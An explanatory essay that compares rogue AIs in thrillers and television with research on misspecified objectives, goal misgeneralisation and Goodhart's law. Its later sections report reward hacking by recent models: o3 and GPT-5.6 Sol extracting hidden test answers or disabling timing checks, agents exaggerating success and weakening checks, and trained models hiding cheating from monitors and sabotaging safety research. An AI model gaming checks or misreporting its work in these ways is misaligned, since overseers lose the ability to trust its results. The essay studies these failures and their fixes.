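# Rogue AI in thrillers and television compared with the real risks of optimising agents

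## Optimising agents and the stories about them

In many thrillers, films and television shows, a rogue artificial intelligence pursues some goal and harms the people in its way. AI safety researchers worry about something that sounds similar. They study systems that choose actions by how well those actions score on some target, and that do damage because the target is not quite what their makers intended. How much do the stories have in common with this risk?

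In Robert Harris's novel *The Fear Index* (2011), a hedge fund's trading program makes a fortune from a market crash it helped cause. In April 2025, the Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that trading models might learn that they profit from market stress, and so act to make it more likely. This match is unusually close, as most stories fit the research in some parts and miss it badly in others.

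### Objectives and proxies

An *optimising agent* is a system that chooses its actions by how well they score on some objective. The *objective* is the quantity that people built or trained the system to increase, such as profit or a test score, or to reduce, such as errors or travel time. A route planner, for example, lists the possible routes, estimates how many minutes each would take and picks the quickest. In symbols, an optimising agent takes the action *a* with the largest expected score, E[*U* | *a*], where *U* is the objective, or its negative if the aim is to reduce it.

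That recipe requires neither consciousness nor ill will, and it gives no weight to anything that *U* leaves out. If *U* counts only minutes, a route past a school gate at closing time scores the same as any other route that takes as long.

People can rarely write down what they really want, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for it. A school wants its pupils to understand physics, and it measures exam marks. Investors want a skilful fund manager, and they look at alpha, the margin by which a fund beats the average return. A proxy fails when there is a way to raise it without serving the aim. A fund can raise its alpha, for example, if everybody else does worse. Bichler and Nitzan (2014), in *The Capitalist Algorithm*, read Harris's novel this way. On their account, the program's built-in goal is to beat the average, and a crash helps it do so.

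Researchers use the term *objective misspecification* for a gap between a system's objective and what its makers wanted, and *reward hacking* for cases where the system then scores well in a way its makers did not intend.

### Writing an objective in, or training towards it

A programmer can write the objective down. The route planner has a line of code that adds up minutes, and anyone who doubts what the program is for can read it.

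Most modern AI is built differently, using deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes this method as learning from examples instead of hand-written instructions. Data passes through layers of simple connected units. When the network makes a mistake on an example, a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to improve its performance. The objective is part of the training procedure. For a model that predicts prices, the Bank of England explains, it is generally to minimise the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between predicted and actual prices in the training data. Programmers write that formula but not the trained network, which need not contain the formula anywhere. The network may not even achieve a low error on new data, because a model that fits old prices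 too closely can fail to predict new ones.

A trained network may not pursue anything itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. Its example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in because a person searched for a shape that would do so, though the cap itself doesn't search for anything. The paper reserves the word "optimiser" for a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. By this definition, an image classifier is usually not an optimiser, even though it has been optimised.

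A network could, however, learn to run such a search, and its internal objective would then be whatever happened to work in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. Its reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, but on those mazes a rule that gives 1 for reaching anything red produces the same scores. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the door, or it may navigate competently to the red objects. If it goes to the red objects, the programmers still made no error in the reward, which was for reaching doors. This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*: the agent learns a goal that fits the training cases but differs from the intended one in new situations.

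The maze is a thought experiment, and the 2019 paper is theoretical. It assumes that internal search is enough to produce coherent goals, though a footnote acknowledges that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

### Language-model agents

Much current safety research concerns a newer kind of system, the *language-model agent*. A language model is a network that is first trained to predict a very large body of text, including fiction, in a stage called *pretraining*. Later stages train it to give useful answers and finish tasks. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result as more text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, requires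 in practice that a system have write access to a computer and be able to choose tools. A system that meets this requirement can do most of a task independently but still relies on a person for the critical decisions. ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code are well-known examples.

Such an agent's objective is not written anywhere in its code. The model has to interpret the user's request, which is in ordinary language, and training has shaped how it does so. Researchers have to measure whether the request and the training together give the agent one steady objective.

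Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried. They argue that a language model is not an optimiser at all until further training makes it act as one. To see how its failures look in practice, they gave several models of 2025, among them Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, the same tasks over and over, generally at least 30 times each, and split the errors with a standard formula:

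Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, as when a model picks the same wrong answer every time, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when a model always fails in the same way, to 1, when every failure is inconsistent. It rose as models reasoned for longer on science questions and took more actions on software repairs. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest ones they were no more coherent, and sometimes less, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate a simple optimiser step by step. Increasing the networks' size reduced bias much faster than variance, which means they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Hägele and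 colleagues expect failures that resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This is evidence against the rogue AI of films, but weaker evidence than it may seem, because the tasks had well-defined right answers and the researchers judged that the objectives behind them were not badly specified. They worry that when an objective is badly specified, the consistent part of the error would come to dominate as models improve. An agent that reliably pursues a bad proxy would resemble a film's rogue AI much more than one that makes inconsistent errors.

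Still, language-model agents differ greatly from the film robot. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, has a calm voice and a red eye, and it is one individual aboard one ship. A language-model agent is a set of weights that can run as many copies at once. It has no body and acts through the accounts and tools that people have given it. Its abilities are also uneven, which is rarely true of AI villains on screen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems that match experts on difficult examinations but fail at some basic tasks.

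### Ten stories

In order of release:

- *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Stanley Kubrick's film puts HAL 9000 in control of a spaceship, and HAL begins to kill the astronauts.
- *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). The United States hands its nuclear missiles to a defence computer, which links up with its Soviet counterpart and takes over the world in the name of preventing war.
- *WarGames* (1983). A teenager breaks into a military computer and starts what he takes to be a game about nuclear war.
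- *The Terminator* (1984). Skynet, a military computer system, starts a nuclear war when people try to switch it off. Jake Coyle and Lindsey Bahr, film writers at the Associated Press, call it perhaps the pre-eminent film vision of AI rule in ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026).
- *The Fear Index* (novel 2011, television series 2022). The program is VIXAL-4, a learning algorithm that, in the description of the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *The Fear Index and Frankenstein Finance*, trades on market data, news stories and, as it turns out, terrorist websites. Josh Hartnett plays its inventor, Alexander Hoffmann, in the television version.
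- *Person of Interest* (2011–2016). In this American series a programmer has built a surveillance system that predicts violent crimes, and a rival system with far fewer restraints later appears.
- *Silicon Valley* (2014–2019). A comedy about a start-up company, in which an AI system carries out its engineers' instructions in ruinously literal ways.
- *Ex Machina* (2015). A young programmer comes to a remote house to judge whether a robot, Ava, is conscious, and Ava uses him to get out. Coyle and Bahr's article, as WTOP carried it, treats the film as being as much about the inventor's ego as about the robot.
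- *M3GAN* (2022). A robot doll with the task of protecting an orphaned girl starts killing those who threaten or upset her.
- *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025). The enemy is the Entity, an AI that has escaped its makers and can enter almost any computer network.

### Three questions to ask of a story

The same plot can be accurate about how a machine goes wrong and hopelessly inaccurate about everything else, so calling a whole story "realistic" or "nonsense" isn't very useful. It helps to ask three separate questions.

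1. Does the harm arise by a mechanism that real systems have? The surface of the story does not matter here. A killer doll counts if the reason it kills is a fault that engineers find in ordinary software.
2. Are the conditions it needs present or plausible? These include how capable the system is, what people have connected it to, and who is in a position to notice.
3. Does the story give a true idea of what would prevent it? An audience that accepts the danger may also take away the cure, and the cure may be useless.

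In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to people losing control of an AI system. They graded each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and had findings that would carry over to the real world. They rated reward hacking, self-preservation and strategic deception "weakly plausible", along with loss of control overall. They rated autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself elsewhere, only "speculative" because two studies pointed in opposite directions. They rated situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and its situation, "weakly implausible".

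These labels grade the evidence and are not probabilities. The most common weakness was in generalising from the laboratory to the world, on which no study scored high. An experiment can therefore show that a mechanism exists without showing that the conditions for harm exist outside the experiment. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may be unable to run a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties, so more research will not necessarily close this gap.

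Conditions also change faster than the studies can track. The review covers models only up to the middle of 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with evidence up to December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control with no clear way back, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. The conditions a story depends on may therefore be absent one year and present a few years later.

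### The questions applied to *WarGames*

In *WarGames*, a boy looking for new computer games dials into a military computer and chooses "Global Thermonuclear War" from a list. This starts a program that keeps running after he hangs up. The program's objective is to win, and that objective doesn't distinguish simulated missiles from real ones.

The mechanism is sound. The program does what its objective rewards, and that objective omits the one distinction people care about, much as the route planner's objective omits the school gate.

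The break-in over a telephone line was believable enough, but the film's plot also needs the government to have taken the officers out of the missile silos and given a computer control of the launch. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement is weaker than a physical barrier, and a later government could reverse it, so this part of the plot is implausible only under present policy.

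WarGames does worse at showing how to prevent the disaster. The crisis ends when the program plays noughts and crosses against itself, finds that every game is a draw, runs through its nuclear wars in the same way and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play". This is bad safety engineering because the program's objective is still to win, and it has only found that this game has no winner. If one of the simulated first strikes had come out ahead, the program would have had every reason to launch. Disconnecting the simulator from the silos and requiring an officer to turn a key would prevent the disaster. In the film's opening scene, an officer refuses to turn his key during what proves to be a drill, and officials bring in the computer because of refusals like his.

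## Machines that do what they were told and not what was meant

The idea of a machine that follows its instructions with terrible results is older than any of these ten stories. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) explained it through fairy tales in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal *Science*. In the Sorcerer's Apprentice, a boy uses magic to make a broom carry water while his master is away, cannot stop it, and nearly drowns before the master returns. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes on a magic paw for £200. Soon an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200.

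Wiener expected the same trouble from real machines if people failed to convey their whole purpose and the machine then acted too fast for them to step in. People had better be sure, he wrote, that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. Its owner could go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsellable bottles before learning he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a learning machine in charge of launching nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. The plot of *WarGames*, released 23 years later, is close to this example.

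Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later made the same argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), using the story of King Midas. Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold. He gets exactly that, so his food and drink turn to gold.

Stories such as W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" show the gap between a wish and its wording, but they don't explain why the wish comes true so horribly. The paw could have produced the £200 from a forgotten bank account instead of as compensation for the son's death. The story needs the paw, or at least fate, to be cruel. An optimising agent has no preference for cruelty. It takes a harmful route only when that route scores higher than the harmless ones or is the first high-scoring one it finds. The danger therefore depends on the details of the objective, which engineers can examine.

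### Four explanations for missing code

A misspecified objective, *U*, ranks some actions differently from *V*, which is what the makers value. The gap does no harm if the action that scores highest on *U* is also good by *V*, but if that action is terrible by *V*, the makers have a problem even though the system will report an excellent score.

*Silicon Valley* has a neat example. Morrow's *AI can get you hamburgers, thousands of them if you're not careful* describes the sixth episode of the last season, in which a programmer named Gilfoyle is short of time and sets his AI to debug some modules of the company's code. The AI deletes the modules. Gilfoyle suggests that deleting all the software may have been the most efficient way to remove all the bugs, which is "technically and statistically correct". MEAWW, an entertainment site, quotes the same phrase in its recap and names the AI as Son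 of Anton.

Gilfoyle adds that neural networks are a black box, so nobody will ever know. He is right to be careful, because at least four failures could have emptied that folder.

| Explanation | How the code disappears | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| Objective misspecification | The objective counts bugs and gives no credit for working software, so deletion scores best. | The objective |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The objective does reward working software. But every faulty module in training was also a useless one, and the system learned to delete faulty modules. | The range of training cases |
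| Ordinary software fault | The system chooses a sensible repair, and a mistake in the code that saves files erases the folder. | The code that saves files |
| Deliberate misuse | An angry employee tells the system to erase the modules, and it does. | Who has access, and to what |

A misspecified objective can exist for years before it leads to reward hacking. A weak debugging tool that can edit only one line at a time will never find mass deletion as a way to lower the bug count, so its owners may conclude that the bug count is a good objective. If they then install a better tool with the same objective, or give the old one wider permissions, it can delete their software.

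The damage may also be slight. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes how OpenAI tried to give its models a "Nerdy" persona. It trained them with a reward model, a second network that scores answers, which happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models began to mention goblins, and so did further models that OpenAI trained on their answers. Nobody at OpenAI wanted this or had written "goblin" into an objective.

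Real cases do not always fit one row of the table. Rogero describes a 2018 study of networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks had learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and did much worse on scans from unfamiliar places. He calls this reward hacking. By the definitions used here it is closer to goal misgeneralisation, because the objective, a correct diagnosis, was right, but the networks learned something else that produced correct diagnoses in training. It could also count as reward hacking if the doctors' real objective was accuracy at every hospital, since a score based on only a few hospitals was a poor proxy for that. The label matters less than the fix, which is to add scans from other hospitals in a way that breaks the link between hospital and disease.

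### A hundred bugs

Suppose the software in *Silicon Valley* has 100 bugs, and an agent's score is minus the number of bugs left. Careful repair that removes 80 bugs scores −20, while deleting the software scores 0, so an optimising agent deletes it. It would still do so if careful repair left only one bug.

The engineers could add a second term to the objective by writing 200 automatic tests, each of which runs the software on some input and checks the output, and changing the score to tests passed minus bugs left. Careful repair would pass 190 tests, because a few of the remaining bugs cause failures, and deleting the software would pass none. But replacing the software with a short list of the 200 expected outputs would pass all 200 tests.

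| Action | Bugs left | Tests passed | First score: minus bugs | Second score: tests minus bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful repair | 20 | 190 | −20 | 170 |
| Delete everything | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| Store the expected outputs | 0 | 200 | **0** | **200** |

Storing the test answers scores 200, 30 points more than repairing the program, but the resulting program is useless for any input outside the tests. If the engineers hide the tests, an agent that can find the hidden file will score 200 again. They could move the file to a separate machine, and the agent would then need to break into that machine or repair the program.

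Patches are still useful because each one makes cheating harder, and together they work once every remaining loophole is harder to find than a genuine repair. Rogero reports general agreement that tests which are harder to exploit reduce reward hacking. But how hard a loophole is to find depends on the model, so a patch that works for one model may fail for its successor.

### Hamburgers, Colossus and M3GAN

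Gilfoyle also asks Son of Anton to find cheap burgers for the office, and 4,000 pounds of raw beef patties arrive. The A.V. Club calls this a literal interpretation of the request. The order makes sense if the objective was to minimise the price of each burger, since raw meat is cheap in bulk. At a quarter of a pound each, the patties would make 16,000 burgers, but the office wanted cooked burgers for a handful of programmers.

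The series finale applies the idea on a larger scale. The company is about to launch PiperNet, a decentralised internet that runs on people's phones, and its AI has been improving the network's data compression. Richard, the chief executive, notices that a text message he sent with four full stops arrived with three. The A.V. Club's *Silicon Valley goes big and goes home* (2019) explains that the network is compressing private messages, so it must have found a way past their encryption.

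The plot is clever because compression works by finding patterns, and well-encrypted text has no visible patterns, so a program scored on how small it makes the data has a good reason to break the encryption first. Its objective doesn't include privacy. The way it breaks the encryption is much less believable. According to *Silicon Valley Ethics* (2020), a post on the theory of computing blog Computational Complexity, the AI has found a general solution to the discrete logarithm problem "in polynomial time". The problem is to find *x* given only *g*, a large prime *p*, and the remainder when *g* to the power *x* is divided by *p*. Calculating the remainder from *x* is quick, but finding *x* from the remainder takes impractically long by any published method for ordinary computers, and many encryption systems depend on that. "Polynomial time" means that using longer numbers would no longer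 help much to keep the encryption secure.

The show is more thoughtful about prevention. If the team just cancelled the launch, competitors would copy or reverse-engineer the work, so the team arranges for the launch to fail in public. The blog's author disagreed with the whole plan. He would accept broken encryption for the medical research the network might make possible, and he pointed out that some forms of encryption would survive. His complaint shows that people can disagree about whether an objective is misspecified because they want different things.

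An easier remedy was available one episode earlier. After the deletion, Richard bans the AI from company work. When the network starts to fail at a festival, he gives the AI complete access to it, although Gilfoyle objects that nobody can control a decentralised network from the top. This illustrates Wiener's warning about machines that people cannot interrupt, and deadline pressure is a realistic reason to ignore it.

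*Colossus* partly fits this pattern. The computer's makers built it to prevent war. If its objective counts only wars, then absolute rule over every government is an excellent solution, because the objective gives no weight to freedom. The killings are harder to explain. When the two governments cut the link between Colossus and its Soviet counterpart, the computers launch missiles at each other's countries, and one destroys a town. An objective that counts wars over the next century might favour this if it made the governments obey, while one that counts deaths from missiles this year would not. The film never states the objective precisely enough to settle which applies. But no objective about war would require the final speech, in which Colossus talks like a human dictator, declaring freedom an illusion and predicting that people will come to love it.

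The makers of Colossus also gave it its own reactor, a radioactive moat and full control of the missiles so that no enemy could interfere with it, but these defences kept them out too. They could have survived giving it a less exact objective if they had kept a way to intervene.

*M3GAN* starts as a good example of a machine that does what it was told and not what was meant, but the film later confuses the idea. Gemma, a roboticist at a toy company, makes a doll that has to protect her niece Cady. After a neighbour's dog attacks Cady, the doll kills the dog. It tears off a bully's ear and chases him into the road, where a car kills him. It kills the neighbour after she harasses the family. An objective that counts only harm to Cady would allow all of this.

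Later the doll murders Gemma's boss and his assistant, who pose no obvious danger to Cady, and in the final fight it attacks Cady herself, which the goal of protecting her cannot explain. Another possible explanation is the short circuit caused by the dog's attack, after which the doll starts to act more independently. That would be an ordinary fault, which a more careful objective would not have prevented. Under either explanation, a limit on the force of the doll's motors would have prevented much of the harm.

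### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them as instruments of control. The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. This happens for several reasons. In the simplest case, choosing the option with the highest score is enough to cause it, even when nobody cheats and the measure is well chosen.

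Suppose a proxy *P* is the sum of an option's true value *V* and an error *ε*:

P = V + ε

Suppose *V* and *ε* are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy *P* is then decent, with a correlation of about 0.71 with the true value *V*. Suppose we then draw 100 options at random and pick the one with the highest *P*.

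The variances of independent quantities add up, so *P* has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average. The winner's proxy score is therefore about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of *P*, so on average they contribute equally to any particular score:

E[V | P] = P / 2

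The winner's true value is about 1.77, half its score. Someone who could see true value directly would have picked an option worth 2.51.

With 10,000 options, the winning score rises to about 5.45 and the true value of the chosen option to 2.72. The overestimate grows from 1.77 to 2.72, but the choice is also better. Under these assumptions, Goodhart's law leads to disappointment but not disaster, because optimising the proxy harder still improves the result, though by less than the score rises.

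That result depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Many real errors have heavier tails, meaning that huge values are uncommon but occur much more often than in a normal distribution. Suppose a scoring bug adds 20 points to one of the 100 options. That option will almost certainly win with a score of about 20, but its true value will be about 0, the same as an option picked at random. More generally, if errors have heavy tails and true values do not, a very high score is nearly always the result of a very large error. As the number of options grows, the winner's true value falls back towards the average, until choosing the highest score is no better than choosing at random.

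Optimising a measure can be worse than doing nothing, because the measure's error is not always independent of the value it is meant to track. Deleting software gives an excellent bug count because it destroys what the count was supposed to protect.

### Reward hacking in recent models

For years the standard example was an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points along the course. The agent steered its boat in circles, collecting points without finishing the race. It had no concept of a race and no way to detect that its behaviour was odd.

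METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a more capable kind of cheat. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 programming and AI research tasks with automatic scoring. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scorer worked out the correct answer, compared the program's answer with it and timed the program. o3's program searched the scorer's running code for the correct answer and returned it. It also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so it appeared almost infinitely fast.

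o3 hacked the reward in 0.7% of runs across METR's broad collection of software tasks, but in about 30% of runs on a smaller collection of AI research tasks, including every run of one task. METR suggests this may be partly because the model could read the whole scoring function in the research tasks, which made it easier to bypass and may have drawn attention to the possibility. Other possible reasons are that these tasks were harder and the surrounding software was different. METR looked for suspicious runs by using another model and by checking unusually high scores, then reviewed them by hand. Each method missed cases that the other caught, so the true rates may be higher.

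A year later the cheating had become bad enough to spoil the measurement. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to find the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the size of the test as more than 100 coding tasks, which take a person between a few minutes and a day. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It caught Sol doing this more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. The result then depended on what to do with those runs:

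| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The middle row is so uncertain because Sol cheated on several of the longest and most informative tasks, and excluding those runs left no data for those tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of its competitors, so the largest number is probably the least accurate. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

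Some of what METR saw closely resembles the bug example. On one task, Sol placed code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A benchmark score is a proxy for ability, and Sol raised its score in ways that give little evidence of whether it could have done the work.

Rogero collects other cases from 2026, which come from many different groups. His report was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, so he may have had a reason to pick alarming cases. The software company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as ones where Opus had looked up a known solution. Transluce, a research group,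 examined coding sessions with real users and found agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained a severe case. The most serious incident, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, apparently also began as an attempt to cheat on a test.

Some evidence suggests that reward hacking can lead to other misconduct. In a November 2025 study that Rogero summarises, Anthropic found that models which learned to hack rewards in training also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this misconduct from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so an ordinary chat with the model would have been falsely reassuring. The experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces the same result, but it weakens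 the view that reward hacking is only a nuisance for people who write tests.

### Does a machine that understands still need a perfect objective?

A sensible reader may object that the best stories here are all about stupid machines. Son of Anton fills an office with beef because it has no concept of lunch. A modern language model does, and if asked to order cheap burgers, it would probably ask how many people were coming. Perhaps the literal-minded machine, like the boat, is out of date, and people can now say what they want in ordinary English and leave the rest to the model's common sense.

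The objection is correct about what models know. METR showed o3's own plan for the graphics-chip task to the model and asked whether it followed the user's intention. o3 answered "no" all ten times. When asked in general terms, models can also explain why such behaviour is undesirable and claim they would never do it.

Knowing what someone intends and acting on it are separate abilities. An optimising agent uses its knowledge to predict what each action will lead to, while its objective determines how each outcome scores. It can therefore have an accurate belief about the user's wishes without that belief affecting the score. Similarly, a student may understand that an exam is supposed to test physics and still memorise the mark scheme. Knowing more can even make matters worse. The boat found its circling route by trial and error, but o3 could cheat as it did only because it understood how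 the scorer worked.

METR tested whether plainer instructions would reduce cheating by o3 on a task where it often cheated. It added one of four sentences to the prompt, ran each version 20 times and recorded how often the model's first response contained a plan to hack the reward. Rogero reprints the results. The original prompt produced such plans in 80% of runs. A request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended produced them in 95%, "Please do not cheat" in 80%, and "Please do not reward hack" in 70%. A sentence that said the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease and asked the model to take no shortcuts also produced them in 70%. On this task, o3 usually planned to cheat even when told not to, though 20 runs per version are too few to show which sentence works best or whether asking for the intended method backfires. The human programmers whom METR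 paid to attempt its tasks had a financial reason to cheat, but METR knows of only one who did so in a comparable way.

The most likely cause is training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, and on programming tasks the score usually comes from an automatic test. If a hack passed the test during training, it was strengthened too. METR's tests gave o3 no reward, so the model had presumably learned to cheat earlier. Rogero cites an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, trained o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers wanted and about what the grading program would reward, then made the two conflict. The model favoured what the grader would reward, and this preference grew stronger as training went on.

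Other evidence supports those who think the problem is fading. The 0.7% rate means that o3 attempted the great majority of ordinary software tasks without detected cheating. On some tasks where it did hack, it consistently said that it had done what the user wanted, so it may have honestly misunderstood the request. A model might also treat a test as a puzzle in which unusual solutions are welcome. METR concedes that its Alzheimer's prompt was contrived and that o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real. There is also no clear trend with ability. Of three studies that Rogero compares, two found that more capable models generally cheat more, each with one developer's models as an exception, and the third found that they cheat less.

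If a model can recognise cheating, developers could in principle train the behaviour away by having one model check another's work and penalise any hack it detects. METR warns that this also rewards hacks the monitor misses, and in some experiments models trained this way kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in their written reasoning. METR suggests using the monitor to find the loophole and then fixing the scorer, which is slower but removes the model's incentive to hide its cheating.

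A stranger remedy from Anthropic's study, which researchers call inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. The model may still hack, but it is then following its instructions, and the hacking leads to much less deception and sabotage. Nobody knows exactly why this works, later research has found gaps in it, and Anthropic recommends it only alongside other safeguards.

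## The trading program that causes a crash: The Fear Index and real markets

Robert Harris set *The Fear Index* in Geneva, mostly on 6 May 2010, a day when American share prices really collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Alexander Hoffmann, a physicist who used to work at the particle laboratory CERN, runs a $10 billion hedge fund, and his program, VIXAL-4, does the trading. The program's name echoes the VIX, known to traders as the fear index, which rises when investors pay more for protection against big moves in share prices.

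Hoffmann's theory is that frightened people behave predictably. In a passage that Bichler and Nitzan quote, he says his firm has compared market movements with how often the media use words such as "panic", "dread" and "anthrax". A program that can predict when investors will become frightened can sell before they do. This part of the story is fairly ordinary, as the Bank of England mentions investment managers who use generative AI to look for trading ideas in social media posts.

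Hoffmann then receives an antique book by Darwin about fear, and the bookshop insists that he ordered it. An intruder gets past the alarms in his house. Somebody moves money through bank accounts in his name and bugs his home and office, apparently on his own instructions. At the fund, VIXAL drops its hedges, the offsetting positions that limit the fund's losses whichever way the market moves. It bets heavily on a fall, then helps to cause it. Hoffmann works out that VIXAL is also behind his other troubles, including the intruder, whom it found on the internet. He destroys the computers it runs on, but it has already copied itself elsewhere and goes on trading. Sky's four-part television adaptation from 2022 keeps this outline.

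Harris describes VIXAL's purpose in more than one way. In one line he compares it to a shark, which nobody can judge morally, and adds that it was "simply behaving like a hedge fund". In another, its sole purpose is to expand until it dominates the earth. Bichler and Nitzan's "beat the average" is a third possible objective. A program scored on profit gains from a crash only if it has bet on one, while a program scored on beating the average gains even if it holds only cash. If the market falls by 10% and the fund makes nothing, the fund has beaten the average by 10 points. If it has also bet half its money on the fall, it makes 5% and beats the average by 15 points. A program built to expand could use the profits to pay for the expansion. A crash helps VIXAL under all three objectives, so the plot works whichever one Harris had in mind.

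### What a crash is worth to a program

A *short position* is a bet that a price will fall. The trader borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. Suppose a program holds a short position that gains 100 in a crash and loses 0.5 otherwise, and that the chance of a crash is 1%. The position is worth, on average:

0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.5

Now suppose the program can do something that costs 1 and raises the chance of a crash to 5%. It might sell a large block of shares very fast, for example, and accept bad prices for them. The position is then worth:

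0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 3.5

An optimising agent scored on profit will do it. Raising the chance of a crash from 1% to only 2% would just cover the cost. If the crash cost everybody else 10,000, neither sum would change, because the objective counts only the fund's money. If the fund's owners care about other people's losses or about staying out of prison, the objective is misspecified.

Four things must be true before a real program would act this way.

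1. The program must be able to take the action. A model that only forecasts prices and shows them to a person cannot sell anything.
2. It must have learned that the action makes a crash more likely. Old price records are a poor teacher here, because they come from a market in which the program was not trading. It would have to practise in a live market, or in a simulator where its own orders move prices. A language model might not need the practice, since it has probably read about market manipulation in pretraining.
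3. Its position must be large enough. If the position were a tenth of the size, it would be worth about 0.05, and paying 1 for a likelier crash would turn that into a loss of about 0.55. The action starts to pay when the position is about a quarter of its original size. The program's trades must also be large enough to move the market at all.
4. No limit or penalty must get in the way. The action adds about 3 to the value of the position, so if regulators catch one manipulator in ten, the fine has to be more than about 30 to make it a bad bet. Even then, the fine deters the program only if its objective counts fines. A broker's computer that refuses the order works whatever the objective is.

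VIXAL can profit from a crash because it drops its hedges. A fully hedged fund makes nothing from a crash, so it has no reason to cause one. Real funds limit their unhedged positions to protect themselves from losses, and this also removes most of the incentive to cause a crash.

### What the Bank of England expects

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the British financial system as a whole, warned in April 2025 that future trading models with more autonomy "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and act accordingly. VIXAL follows the same strategy in The Fear Index. The Bank added that misconduct such as collusion might emerge without the human manager intending it or knowing about it.

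The Committee gave no example of a program that had done this, and reported that autonomous AI trading models did not yet seem to be widely used. In the Bank's 2024 survey, financial firms said that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Trading firms mostly used AI to predict prices, and those that had adopted neural networks generally kept them within fixed rules, with a person involved. Some were experimenting with networks that could run a whole strategy alone. These networks needed much more good data than many markets can supply, and could behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those in their training.

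A year later, the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reported that there was still little evidence that firms used advanced AI, including agents, in core trading and investment. One important reason was that firms thought systems they could neither interpret nor predict would bring more risk than profit. The Committee expected this to change, perhaps quickly, as the technology improved. It also pointed out that a firm deciding whether to use AI agents may ignore costs that fall on others, such as a market more prone to sharp movements. The 10,000 left out of the sums above represents costs of this kind.

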